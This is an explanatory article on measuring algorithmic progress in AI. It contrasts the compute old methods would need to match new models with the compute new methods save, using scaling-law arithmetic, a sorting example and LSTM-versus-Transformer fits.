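# Two measures of algorithmic progress in AI: the extra compute old methods would need and the compute new methods save

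## Training compute, scaling curves and the meaning of a better algorithm

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in the methods developers use to train models, as distinct from growth in the computing power they use. Researchers usually express it as a reduction in the computation needed to train an equally good model. If developers can now train a model with a tenth of the computation that an equally good one took four years ago, their methods have become ten times more efficient by this measure. Most recent estimates concern language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues.

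### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers.

The number of operations needed to train a language model is easy to approximate. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the arithmetic for the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work back through the network and calculate corrections. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. For Chinchilla, a 2022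 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, that is roughly 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Training compute here covers a single training run. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early OpenAI attempt to measure algorithmic progress, counted only the final run and excluded earlier experiments and the compute needed to use the finished model. It also distinguished floating-point operations (FLOP) from dollar cost. Entrants to a public contest cut the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in under a year. The FLOP needed for that accuracy fell only about tenfold in four years. Dollar costs also reflect faster chips, cheaper cloud rental and how fully a program uses the chips.

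### Loss and the scaling curve

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. At a loss of 3.9, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in fifty.

Even a perfect predictor would incur some loss, called the irreducible loss (E), because text is not fully predictable. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) identifies E with the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability of the text itself. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss, which *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets as approximately the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Researchers can't observe E directly,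 so they estimate it by fitting a curve to many training runs. Some data are too noisy for this, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) generally sets E to zero, and reports that this made no practical difference to its estimates.

As training compute C grows, the reducible loss falls along something close to a power law:

L − E = A × C^(−a)

For a fixed set of algorithms, this relation is called a scaling curve. The constant A sets the curve's height, and a is the scaling exponent. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the curve becomes a straight line with slope −a, so a larger exponent gives a steeper line.

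Measured exponents are small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and found an exponent of 0.093 for a modern Transformer. Suppose such a model reaches a loss of 3.9 with 10^17 FLOP (the starting point is invented, the exponent is theirs). The law then gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
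|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 2.00 | 3.90 |
| 10^18 | 1.61 | 3.51 |
| 10^19 | 1.30 | 3.20 |
| 10^20 | 1.05 | 2.95 |

Every tenfold increase in compute removes about 19 percent of the reducible loss, so halving that loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. With an exponent of 0.154, the value that Gundlach and colleagues cite from the Chinchilla work, halving it would take only about 90 times. They note that the Chinchilla team used different data and a different tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. The exponent is therefore not universal, and a small difference in it produces a large difference when loss is converted into compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as an empirical model that holds over the range researchers have tested, not as a theorem about all scales.

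The curve also depends on how the developer spends each budget. A given number of FLOP can pay for a large model that sees little text or a small one that sees a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues described the trade-off by splitting the reducible loss into two terms:

L = E + P/N^α + Q/D^β

The first fraction is the loss from having too few parameters, and the second is the loss from having too little training data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants P, Q, α and β to more than 400 models. Compute-optimal training means choosing N and D to make L as small as possible while 6 × N × D stays within the compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla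 with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but gave it a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0.

Their result became a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, that ratio is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget. Many developers use far more tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Such a model uses more training compute than was necessary to reach its loss, so judging its developer's algorithms by training compute alone underrates them.

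### What counts as an algorithm

In this literature "algorithm" covers nearly every choice that goes into a training run apart from its size. Gundlach and colleagues include the architecture, or layout of the network. The largest change of that kind in language modelling was the move to Transformers from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that processes text one token after another. They include the optimiser, which is the rule for turning errors into adjustments of the parameters, and the details of the training recipe, such as how large those adjustments should be at each stage. They also include the division of the budget between model size and data. Chinchilla therefore counts as an algorithmic advance although its architecture was Gopher's. (It was not a perfectly clean test, since Hoffmann and colleagues also switched to a newer optimiser and slightly altered the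 tokeniser and the mix of training text.)

Measures based on training compute leave out some real improvements. FlashAttention, a way of organising the Transformer's calculations, saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP. Ho and colleagues study only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk text, and exclude later refinements such as fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason in steps.

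Data is hard to classify because a better selection of text can lower the compute needed for a given result, as a better optimiser can, but is not an algorithm in the ordinary sense. Hernandez and Brown listed data as a third driver of progress beside algorithms and compute. Ho and colleagues counted data quality among the algorithmic improvements. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it, partly because losses measured on different bodies of text are hard to compare.

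This choice matters a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compare changes to the model since GPT-2 (2019) with changes to the training text. GPT-2 learned mainly from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, builders of open datasets were drawing on scrapes of the whole internet and training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han write that, on a naive interpretation, most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 was data engineering. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, reached a similar view from experience in the field, naming only a few algorithmic changes from the past three years or so and judging that better data had a much larger effect than most of them.

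What an estimate of algorithmic progress includes depends partly on how it is measured. An experimenter can hold the training text fixed and change one component, but this isn't possible when comparing the compute and performance of released models, so the improvement that compute doesn't explain includes the effect of data along with everything else. Beren argues in the forum post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for that remainder. Anson Ho, joint first author of the 2024 estimate, has come to much the same view. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, he writes "software progress" instead, to allow for the possibility that the gains come from data. Epoch AI also uses the heading *AI software progress* to cover algorithms, data quality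 and training techniques. The term "algorithmic progress" remains common, often with this broader meaning.

### Why a compute factor

Developers more often announce progress as a higher score on a benchmark, a standard test. Hernandez and Brown saw several problems with adding up such scores. Different tests use different units, and even equal gains on one test can represent different amounts of improvement. Going from 94.99 to 99.99 percent accuracy cuts errors by a factor of about 500, while going from 89 to 94 percent cuts them by less than half. Tests also become less useful as systems master them. Systems took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 9 months on GLUE, a set of language tasks. A record score may also come more from a bigger budget than from a better method, and most papers do not separate the two.

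They addressed this by holding performance fixed and counting the compute needed to reach it, much as computer scientists compare sorting methods by the number of steps each needs to sort a list. They found that a 2019 network could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with 44 times fewer FLOP. Chinchilla's 7.6-point lead on MMLU is hard to compare with other improvements, but it can also be expressed as a saving in compute. Ho and colleagues calculated that the corrected split between model size and data cut the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest language models.

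Such a factor is usually called a compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues define it as the factor f for which a new algorithm needs compute C/f to match the performance an old algorithm reaches with compute C. They write it as f(C) because it may depend on how much compute the old algorithm used.

Researchers still have to choose a test and a level of performance on it. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Ho illustrated how much the test matters with two measures of language models. Loss fell fairly steadily over the years, while the length of text a model could handle at once grew slowly until around 2022 and then rose sharply. The level also matters. In one study of image classifiers, the estimated time for the required compute to halve varied tenfold depending on the accuracy threshold.

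### The left shift and effective compute

The standard graph has training compute on the horizontal axis, on a logarithmic scale, and capability on the vertical axis. With the algorithms fixed, capability rises with compute. A better algorithm moves the line to the left, because every level of capability takes less compute. The horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the compute-equivalent gain, and the vertical distance is the extra capability from the same compute. When researchers plot loss instead of capability, the lines slope downwards, but a better algorithm still moves them to the left.

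In the power law, a shift by a factor g amounts to replacing C with g × C:

L − E = A × (g × C)^(−a)

With g = 3 and the curve from the table, the new algorithm reaches a loss of 3.9 with about 3.3 × 10^16 FLOP, where the old one took 10^17. If the developer uses the full 10^17 FLOP, the reducible loss drops from 2.00 to about 1.81, and the old algorithm would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP to match that.

Effective compute, g × C, is physical compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor g, measured relative to the algorithms of a base year. In a summary of Hernandez and Brown's work for general readers, OpenAI compared it to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a FLOP accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. Ho and colleagues build effective compute from effective parameters and effective data, whose growth rates add. If each doubles every two years through better algorithms alone, effective compute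 doubles every year.

Effective compute lets researchers put hardware, spending and algorithms on one scale. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold efficiency gain over the same years to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. This estimate assumes that an efficiency gain measured at AlexNet's level of performance also holds for the largest runs of 2018. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest and guessed that 25 was too low.

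Forecasters need the efficiency factor to estimate when a capability will first arrive and how soon other developers, or people with dangerous aims, will be able to afford it. The first estimate also requires a projection of physical compute. The second depends partly on how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Ho's 2026 essay gives the example of novices who might eventually train their own model that can help develop biological weapons.

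The lines in the picture are parallel, so it gives the same factor for the extra compute that old algorithms would need to match new models and for the compute that new algorithms save in matching old ones. Ho describes this as an oversimplification, and he had already asked in his 2024 note whether the two factors are equal.

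## The two definitions and the condition under which they agree

In that note, posted in June 2024, Ho asked which is larger: the increase in compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match the performance of 2024 algorithms, or the decrease in compute when 2024 algorithms match the performance of 2020 ones. He wrote that people often conflate the two, although the values may differ, especially for years further apart, such as 2014 and 2024. There was little reliable experimental evidence, and he left the question for future work.

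The definitions alone determine when the two measures must agree and which is larger when they differ, but finding how far apart they are for real algorithms requires experiments.

### Required compute and saved compute

The phrase "the performance of 2020 algorithms" is ambiguous because performance also depends on how much compute a developer uses, so the comparison needs two particular models. Suppose one developer trained an old model with the old algorithms and compute C1, reaching performance p1. Later, another trained a new model with the new algorithms and compute C2, reaching performance p2. Let Old(p) and New(p) be the least compute needed to reach performance p with the old and new algorithms, respectively.

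The required-compute ratio, R, is the compute the old algorithms would need to match the new model, divided by the compute that model used:

R = Old(p2) / C2

The saved-compute ratio, S, is the compute the old model used, divided by the compute the new algorithms need to match it:

S = C1 / New(p1)

The literature has no settled name for either measure. They are easy to mix up because a value of 10 means a tenfold improvement in both.

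### The gap between the curves

Each ratio compares the old and new algorithms at equal performance. Define the gap at performance p as

G(p) = Old(p) / New(p)

If neither developer wasted compute, then C1 = Old(p1) and C2 = New(p2), and substitution gives S = G(p1) and R = G(p2). So S and R are values of the same function, G, at two levels of performance.

On the standard graph of capability against compute, S is the horizontal distance from the old model's dot left to the new methods' curve, and R is the horizontal distance from the new model's dot right to the old methods' curve. Stretching or squeezing the vertical axis changes neither distance, so a difference between R and S does not come from the units of performance.

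In his note, Ho lists choosing a performance threshold and choosing between these two ratios as separate difficulties. On the graph they are the same difficulty, because choosing S sets the threshold at the old model's performance and choosing R sets it at the new model's.

Now suppose the curves are parallel, with the new one a fixed distance to the left. On a logarithmic axis a fixed distance is a fixed ratio, so for some constant g,

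log Old(p) − log New(p) = log g

at every level of performance. Then G(p) = g everywhere, and both S and R equal g, whichever two models we compare. The reverse also holds. Take any two levels of performance and imagine an old model at the lower one and a new model at the higher one. If R equals S for every such pair, the gap is the same at all levels and the curves are parallel.

Two power laws with the same exponent and the same irreducible loss meet this condition. If the old curve is L − E = A_old × C^(−a) and the new one is L − E = A_new × C^(−a), the old methods need (A_old / A_new)^(1/a) times as much compute as the new ones at every loss.

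The new model normally performs better than the old one, so R is the gap at the higher performance level. When the curves aren't parallel, R is therefore larger than S if the gap widens as performance improves, and smaller if it narrows. A gap that narrowed and then widened could give equal values by coincidence, so one matching pair doesn't prove the curves are parallel.

Models of AI progress often assume the parallel case. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the usual formula as capability = algorithm level × training compute. If the algorithm level rises from 100 to 1,000, both ratios are 10 at any scale. The paper calls this model misspecified, citing evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that progress has favoured large training runs, and offers an extreme alternative in which the formula holds only while training compute exceeds the algorithm level. Once the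 algorithm level reaches training compute, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at the square of the compute.

R and S can then differ tenfold, as in this invented example. Suppose the algorithm level again rises from 100 to 1,000. An old model with 100 units of compute reaches a capability of 10,000. The new algorithms also need 100 units to reach that capability, so they save no compute and S is 1. A new model with 1,000 units reaches a capability of 1,000,000. The old algorithms would need 10,000 units to match it, so R is 10.

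*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also uses a single multiplier for simplicity. It acknowledges that the multiplier would grow with compute if the scaling exponent changed, but argues that its results would still hold.

### Indexing the gap by compute

The compute-equivalent gain function of Gundlach and colleagues, f(C), describes the same gap, but its input is the old algorithm's compute instead of a level of performance: where the old algorithm uses C, the new one needs C / f(C). The old model used C1, so

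S = f(C1)

R takes one more step. To match the new model, the old algorithm needs R × C2, by the definition of R. That is the amount at which we have to evaluate the function:

R = f(R × C2)

R appears on both sides because the function f takes the old algorithm's compute as its input, and that compute is unknown. It is the value X at which X / f(X) equals C2, and R is then X / C2.

The value f(C2) is S for an old-style model trained with C2, the new model's compute. It equals R only if the function has the same value at C2 and R × C2, for example because it is constant between them.

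### A worked example from sorting

For sorting, we can write down both curves exactly. Hernandez and Brown point out that the number of steps needed to sort a list of n items grows as n² for many methods, but on average as n × log n for quicksort. We use idealised versions that take exactly n² and n × log2 n steps, where log2 n is the power to which 2 must be raised to give n. Performance is the length of the list, and the budget is 10^12 steps.

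With that budget the old method sorts a list of 10^6 items. The new method sorts the same list in 10^6 × 19.9 steps, or about 2 × 10^7, so S is about 50,000.

If the new method uses the whole budget instead, it sorts about 2.9 × 10^10 items. To sort that many, the old method would need the square of that number of steps, about 8.3 × 10^20, so R is about 830 million. Both figures correctly describe the same improvement, although one is more than 16,000 times the other.

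The gap at length n is n² / (n × log2 n), or n / log2 n, which grows with n. If the old method takes C steps, the gap is f(C) = √C / log2 √C. At C = 10^12 the gap is 50,000, which is S. It reaches 830 million at C = 8.3 × 10^20.

A smaller budget brings the two ratios closer, and an improvement by a constant factor makes them equal:

| New method's steps | Budget | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| n × log2 n | 10^6 | about 100 | about 3,900 |
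| n × log2 n | 10^12 | about 50,000 | about 830 million |
| n² / 10 | 10^6 | 10 | 10 |
| n² / 10 | 10^12 | 10 | 10 |

A new method that takes n² / 10 steps shifts the curve without changing its shape, so a test at any one size gives the right factor for all sizes.

In a 2021 survey of 113 algorithm problems, cited in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026), Sherry and Thompson found that even in classical computer science, only 14 percent had seen dramatic improvements in running time and around half had seen minimal improvement. Computer scientists can report such gains without choosing between R and S by stating how the required computation grows with the size of the problem. Hernandez and Brown considered a similar analysis impractical for deep learning, where solutions are approximate and researchers lack a clear measure of a problem's difficulty.

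### Which ratio the standard definitions use

Hernandez and Brown use both ratios in the same paper. Their AlexNet measurement gives S, and OpenAI's summary of the paper also defines algorithmic efficiency as a reduction in the compute needed to train a specific capability.

Their definition of effective compute takes the opposite approach. It compares the cost of training the leading models of 2018 with what it would have cost to scale up the models of 2012 until they reached the same capabilities. By scaling up, they mean adding compute, the parameters and data that go with it, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". This definition corresponds to R, but the 25-fold gain they used in their estimate was a measurement of S.

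They were aware of the problem, and it is a large part of why they thought 25 was too low. AlexNet reached an accuracy that no earlier system had reached, and their measurement does not count whatever made that possible. They offered two informed guesses, not measurements, of how much such advances matter. As an illustration, they wrote that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, until it could play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They also suggested that new capabilities might account for a further factor of 100 or more in efficiency.

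Their argument suggests another way to picture the two ratios, by following one capability through time. As methods improve, the compute needed to reach it falls, both before and after anyone first reaches it. R measures the fall up to the capability's first appearance, and S measures the fall from then on. Hernandez and Brown thought the earlier fall might often be faster, in which case R would usually exceed S. In the words of OpenAI's summary, breakthroughs may have brought the compute needed for a new capability down from "totally infeasible" to "merely high".

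The term "compute-equivalent gain" has also acquired both meanings. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, studied techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They define the gain in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the technique, and measure its performance.
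2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute and with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C' that a model without the technique would need to match the second result.
4. Divide C' by C.

The performance to match is the improved model's, so this is R for two models with equal budgets. Davidson and colleagues add that developers must have trained the models compute-optimally, since otherwise part of the ratio reflects waste, and that the result is relative to a model family, because different families turn compute into capability at different rates. They also note that gains may change with scale. For example, prompting a model to reason step by step typically helps larger models more. They didn't try to quantify this effect and calculated each gain at the scale used in the paper that introduced the technique.

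Gundlach and colleagues build on that framework but reverse the comparison. Their f(C) starts from the old model's compute and performance, so it gives S. They distinguish the function f, which covers all scales, from a "multiplier", its value for one reference model. They note that if the function is constant, it can be measured at any performance level that both algorithms can reach. They rely on this when they compare small changes to the Transformer at a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that all the altered models reached. For those changes, R and S should be about equal if the gains are constant over the relevant range.

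Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) defines the gain as the ratio of the compute two algorithms need to reach a given level of performance. This is G(p), with the level left unspecified. In the paper's illustration, an improvement worth a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP could be worth a factor of 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP, so a quoted gain is not very informative unless the level at which it applies is also given.

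Less technical writing often drops the distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the wording of S when it states that algorithmic efficiency has improved roughly two- to sixfold a year, "reducing the compute needed for equivalent performance". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the wording of R when it defines effective training compute as the increase in raw computation needed to reach the same performance without any algorithmic innovation. It then compounds an estimate of threefold yearly improvement in training efficiency over the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which gives a multiplier of about 80, on top of a roughly 10,000-fold rise in physical compute. If that threefold rate describes savings at fixed performance, the multiplier fits the paper's own definition only when the curves are parallel. If the gap widened with performance, old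 methods would have needed more than 80 times the compute to match GPT-4.

### Catch-up, the frontier and the missing training run

Catch-up progress and frontier progress differ in a similar way. Catch-up progress is S expressed as an annual rate, which is how fast the compute needed to reach an already achieved capability falls. It determines how soon after one developer reaches a capability another can reach it with a tenth of the compute. Frontier progress is the rise in the best available capability that comes from better algorithms, for a given growth in compute. Its equivalent in compute is R, the factor by which developers using the old methods would have had to enlarge their training run to get the same result.

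Developers who are catching up may also train on the outputs of the model they want to match, which the first developer could not do. Ho notes in a later essay for Epoch AI that this kind of copying lowers the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not enable higher ones.

Researchers can observe S much more easily than R because the new algorithms exist, the old model's performance is on record, and matching it usually takes less compute than the original training did. Hernandez and Brown could train the newer networks themselves, and an analyst who can't run experiments can look for later models of about the same capability. Ho explains in the Epoch AI essay that analysts use a narrow range of capability because they would find no models at exactly one level.

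The observed value of S is still imperfect, partly because developers rarely tune new methods to reach old levels of performance with little compute. Hernandez and Brown expected that tuning the newer networks for AlexNet's level of performance could only increase the savings they measured.

R depends on a training run that gives the old algorithms far more compute than anyone had given them before, and such runs almost never took place. Developers have little reason to pay for one once better methods are available. In the sorting example, a computer that performs a billion steps a second could check S in a fiftieth of a second but would need about 26,000 years to check R directly. In a more realistic example from the Epoch AI essay, Ho points out that we can't tell from data on released models what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of its time.

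Sometimes the missing run exists because another developer had already trained a much larger model without the improvement. Davidson and colleagues use such cases to set lower bounds. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. They estimate that GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. The comparison can't show how much more, and a gain on tests that reward the use of a calculator is weak evidence of gains in other abilities.

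In most cases researchers have to extrapolate. They train small models with the old algorithms, fit a scaling curve and extend it to the new model's performance. Hernandez and Brown proposed this for gains that would be too expensive to observe. Extrapolation is safe in the sorting example because the n² formula holds at every length, but a curve fitted to small neural networks may not hold for larger ones. With a scaling exponent of 0.093, a 10 percent error in the old algorithm's reducible loss changes R by a factor of about 2.8.

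Researchers also have to decide what still counts as the old algorithm at the larger scale. Hernandez and Brown's definition allows extra data and some tuning. They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute, which might well have included inventing better methods. They gave this up because nobody could observe the result. The nearest substitute they could think of was to have physicists and mathematicians who didn't know modern machine learning work on the problems without access to modern results, which would be very expensive.

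Over long periods R can also become too large to be useful. Hernandez and Brown extend the comparison back to brute-force search, where the factor is astronomical, and they concede that it might not mean much. A developer limited to the old methods would have gone without the result rather than use that much more compute. For such cases they recommend analysing the graph of performance against training compute, which shows the gap at every level.

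## When the new scaling curve is steeper: LSTMs and Transformers

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is the main case in language modelling where experiments suggest that the new method's scaling curve is steeper. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of both kinds and fitted a power law to each kind. The fitted constants are enough to calculate R and S at any amount of compute, but the values for large models require extrapolating far beyond the models they trained.

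An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. At each step, learned gates control how much of the memory the network keeps, what it adds and how much feeds into the next prediction. The network can use earlier text only through what remains in this memory. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, which instead accesses earlier tokens directly through an operation called attention. For each token, it calculates how relevant every earlier token in its window is and combines information from them accordingly. A Transformer can also process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which makes good use of parallel chips. This parallel processing saves time rather than FLOP, so neither R nor S includes the gain.

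### Two power laws with different exponents

Suppose the old and new algorithms follow these curves:

Old: L − E = A_old × C^(−a)

New: L − E = A_new × C^(−b)

The new exponent b is larger than the old exponent a, and both curves have the same irreducible loss E. Now take one model of each kind, both trained with compute C, and let V be the logarithm of the old model's reducible loss divided by the new model's:

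V = ln(A_old / A_new) + (b − a) × ln C

On a graph with logarithmic axes, V is the vertical distance between the curves at C. It is positive when the new model is better.

To find R, give the old algorithm R times as much compute. Its reducible loss shrinks by a factor of R^a, and this has to close the whole gap, so a × ln R = V. To find S, divide the new algorithm's compute by S. Its reducible loss grows by a factor of S^b, and this also has to equal the gap, so b × ln S = V. The results are:

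ln R = V / a

ln S = V / b

R = S^(b/a)

Both ratios express the same difference in loss as a multiple of compute. R is larger because it uses the old curve, where a given reduction in loss takes more compute. If the new exponent is 1.5 times the old one, a tenfold saving in compute corresponds to an R of about 32, and a hundredfold saving to an R of 1,000.

If the exponents are equal, V does not depend on C, and both ratios equal the constant factor for parallel curves. If the new curve is steeper, V grows with compute. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies R by 10^((b−a)/a) and S by 10^((b−a)/b).

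The relation R = S^(b/a) holds only when the two models use the same compute. If the new model used more, as newer models usually do, S depends on V at the old model's compute, while R depends on V at the new model's compute, where V is larger. R is then greater than S^(b/a).

The constants A_old and A_new are hard to interpret by themselves because each is the reducible loss that its formula gives at 1 FLOP, far less compute than any real training run uses. When the exponents differ, the better algorithm can have the larger constant, as the Transformer does here.

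### The scaling experiment

Gundlach and colleagues scaled up a modern Transformer, a historical Transformer close to the original design (which they call "Retro"), and a plain LSTM of a kind that predates the Transformer. Retro differs from the modern Transformer in four components: the function applied inside the network's units, the method of keeping its internal numbers in range, the way it represents the order of tokens, and the schedule for the size of the training adjustments.

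They trained each design at eight widths. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 11.2 million. They trained every model on a sample of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, using the same tokeniser and passages of 128 tokens. They measured the FLOP with a profiler, a program that counts the operations in a short stretch of training.

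The researchers trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual 20. The extra training does not harm the fit because they used points from the whole of each run, not just its end, and kept only those that no other run of the same design beat on both loss and compute. If a run continued past its most efficient stage, a larger model's run would supply the best point at that amount of compute. Stopping too early could have distorted the curve.

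The learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments during training, can greatly affect the result. Gundlach and colleagues tested a wide range of rates on at least four sizes of each design, then searched more finely around the best ones. They fitted a power law to the best rate as a function of width and used it to set the rate for every size. They gave all three designs the same amount of tuning.

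For the LSTM, they took most of the settings, including a single layer, from a 2017 study of well-tuned LSTMs by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom. They did not follow its recommendation to use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. LSTM developers at that time used dropout to stop models from memorising small datasets, but it made results worse when web text was plentiful. Removing it lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

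They also trained the LSTM with AdamW, the modern Transformer's optimiser, although most leading LSTMs had used other optimisers. The experiment therefore combines an old architecture with a partly modern training recipe. R and S from these curves cover the change of architecture and the four later refinements, but not other improvements from the same years, such as the better split between model size and data.

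### The fitted curves and the measured gaps

After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, the researchers fitted each power law to the best points from 10^16 FLOP upwards:

| Design | Exponent | A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Historical Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

Halving the reducible loss, which takes a modern Transformer about 1,700 times the compute, takes an LSTM about 31,000 times.

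In the revised version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues report that the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. They extrapolate a factor of about 77 at the compute of leading models in 2017. The corresponding factors in the first version, from November 2025, were 6.3, 26 and 91, and commentators often quote those numbers. The extrapolated gap is a large part of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct for 2012 to 2023 in the revised version.

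Each measured gap is both S for an LSTM at that loss and R for a Transformer at that loss. On the fitted curves, the LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, and the Transformer needs about 3 × 10^16. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho gives the older values as the efficiency gains at 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Those are the amounts the Transformer uses, so the gains are values of R. A reader who took 3 × 10^16 FLOP to be the LSTM's compute would overstate S, which is about 10 at that compute.

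It is harder to tell how much compute the factor of 77 applies to, because the paper gives no FLOP figure for 2017. On the fitted curves, it would be R for models with about 6 × 10^17 FLOP or S for models with about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. The second amount is nearly 80 times the first because it is the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer that uses the first.

### R and S from the fits

Gundlach and colleagues do not report both ratios. The values below are this reference's arithmetic from their rounded constants, for an LSTM and a modern Transformer trained with the same compute:

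| Compute of each model (FLOP) | S | R | R / S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 15 | 2.1 |
| 10^18 | 26 | 91 | 3.5 |
| 10^20 | 94 | 540 | 5.8 |
| 10^22 | 340 | 3,200 | 9.6 |

At 10^18 FLOP, the fitted LSTM has a loss of 4.37 and the Transformer 3.73. Their reducible losses are 2.47 and 1.83, so V, the logarithm of the ratio, is about 0.302. Dividing V by 0.093 gives ln S = 3.25, and dividing it by 0.067 gives ln R = 4.51. The Transformer could match the LSTM with 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP, while the LSTM would need 9.1 × 10^19 FLOP to match the Transformer.

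The ratio of the exponents, b/a, is about 1.39, so a tenfold saving corresponds to an R of about 24 and a hundredfold saving to an R of about 600. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies S by 1.9 and R by 2.4, so the two measures move further apart as models get larger.

The table's figures are approximate. At a loss of 5.3, the rounded constants give a gap of 6.8, while the paper reports 7.9. At 4.4, they give 25, while the paper reports 29. Rounding alone could explain these differences. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.0665 instead of 0.067, with the same constant A, it would need about a third more compute to reach a loss of 5.3.

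### A comparison with nearly parallel curves

The historical Transformer is a control. Its exponent of 0.089 is close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so the two ratios, S and R, should nearly agree. The same arithmetic gives an S of about 1.31 and an R of about 1.33 at 10^18 FLOP.

The size of this gain is uncertain. At a loss of 5.3, the paper's fits give 1.33, while the rounded constants give almost no gap. Reading the gap from individual training curves instead of the fits gives 2.7, according to a footnote. It is more certain that R and S are close, because their agreement depends mainly on the ratio of the exponents, which is about 1.04. Even if S were 2.7, R would be less than 5 percent higher than S.

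Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained the modern Transformer with stochastic gradient descent, an older and simpler optimiser. AdamW needed roughly half as much compute, but the two curves had almost the same slope. Most of the changes they tested therefore shifted the curve in parallel, as in the standard picture, and the LSTM was the exception.

Small experiments may still miss some of what later refinements contribute. In a comment on Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post that relies heavily on this paper, one reader argued that testing at such small scales could easily cause large errors and that the post might therefore underestimate progress. Byrnes accepted only that minor inaccuracies were likely. We can't tell from the fitted curves who is right, because even the slight difference between the two Transformers'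 exponents would raise both R and S to about 2 at 10^22 FLOP.

### How far the extrapolation goes

Ho describes the larger estimates as a heroic extrapolation. The Transformer runs used at most about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs less than 10^17, but the paper applies the results to models trained with 10^23 FLOP. He adds that the finding of scale dependence might itself depend on the scale of the experiments.

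The LSTM's exponent comes from an even narrower range of compute, only about a factor of ten, because the fit starts at 10^16 FLOP. Across that range, the fitted reducible loss falls from 3.36 to 2.88. With the modern Transformer's exponent, it would fall to 2.71. The evidence for a different slope is therefore a difference in loss of about 0.17 at the upper end. That is large enough to measure, but it gives little support for predictions about models 100,000 times larger.

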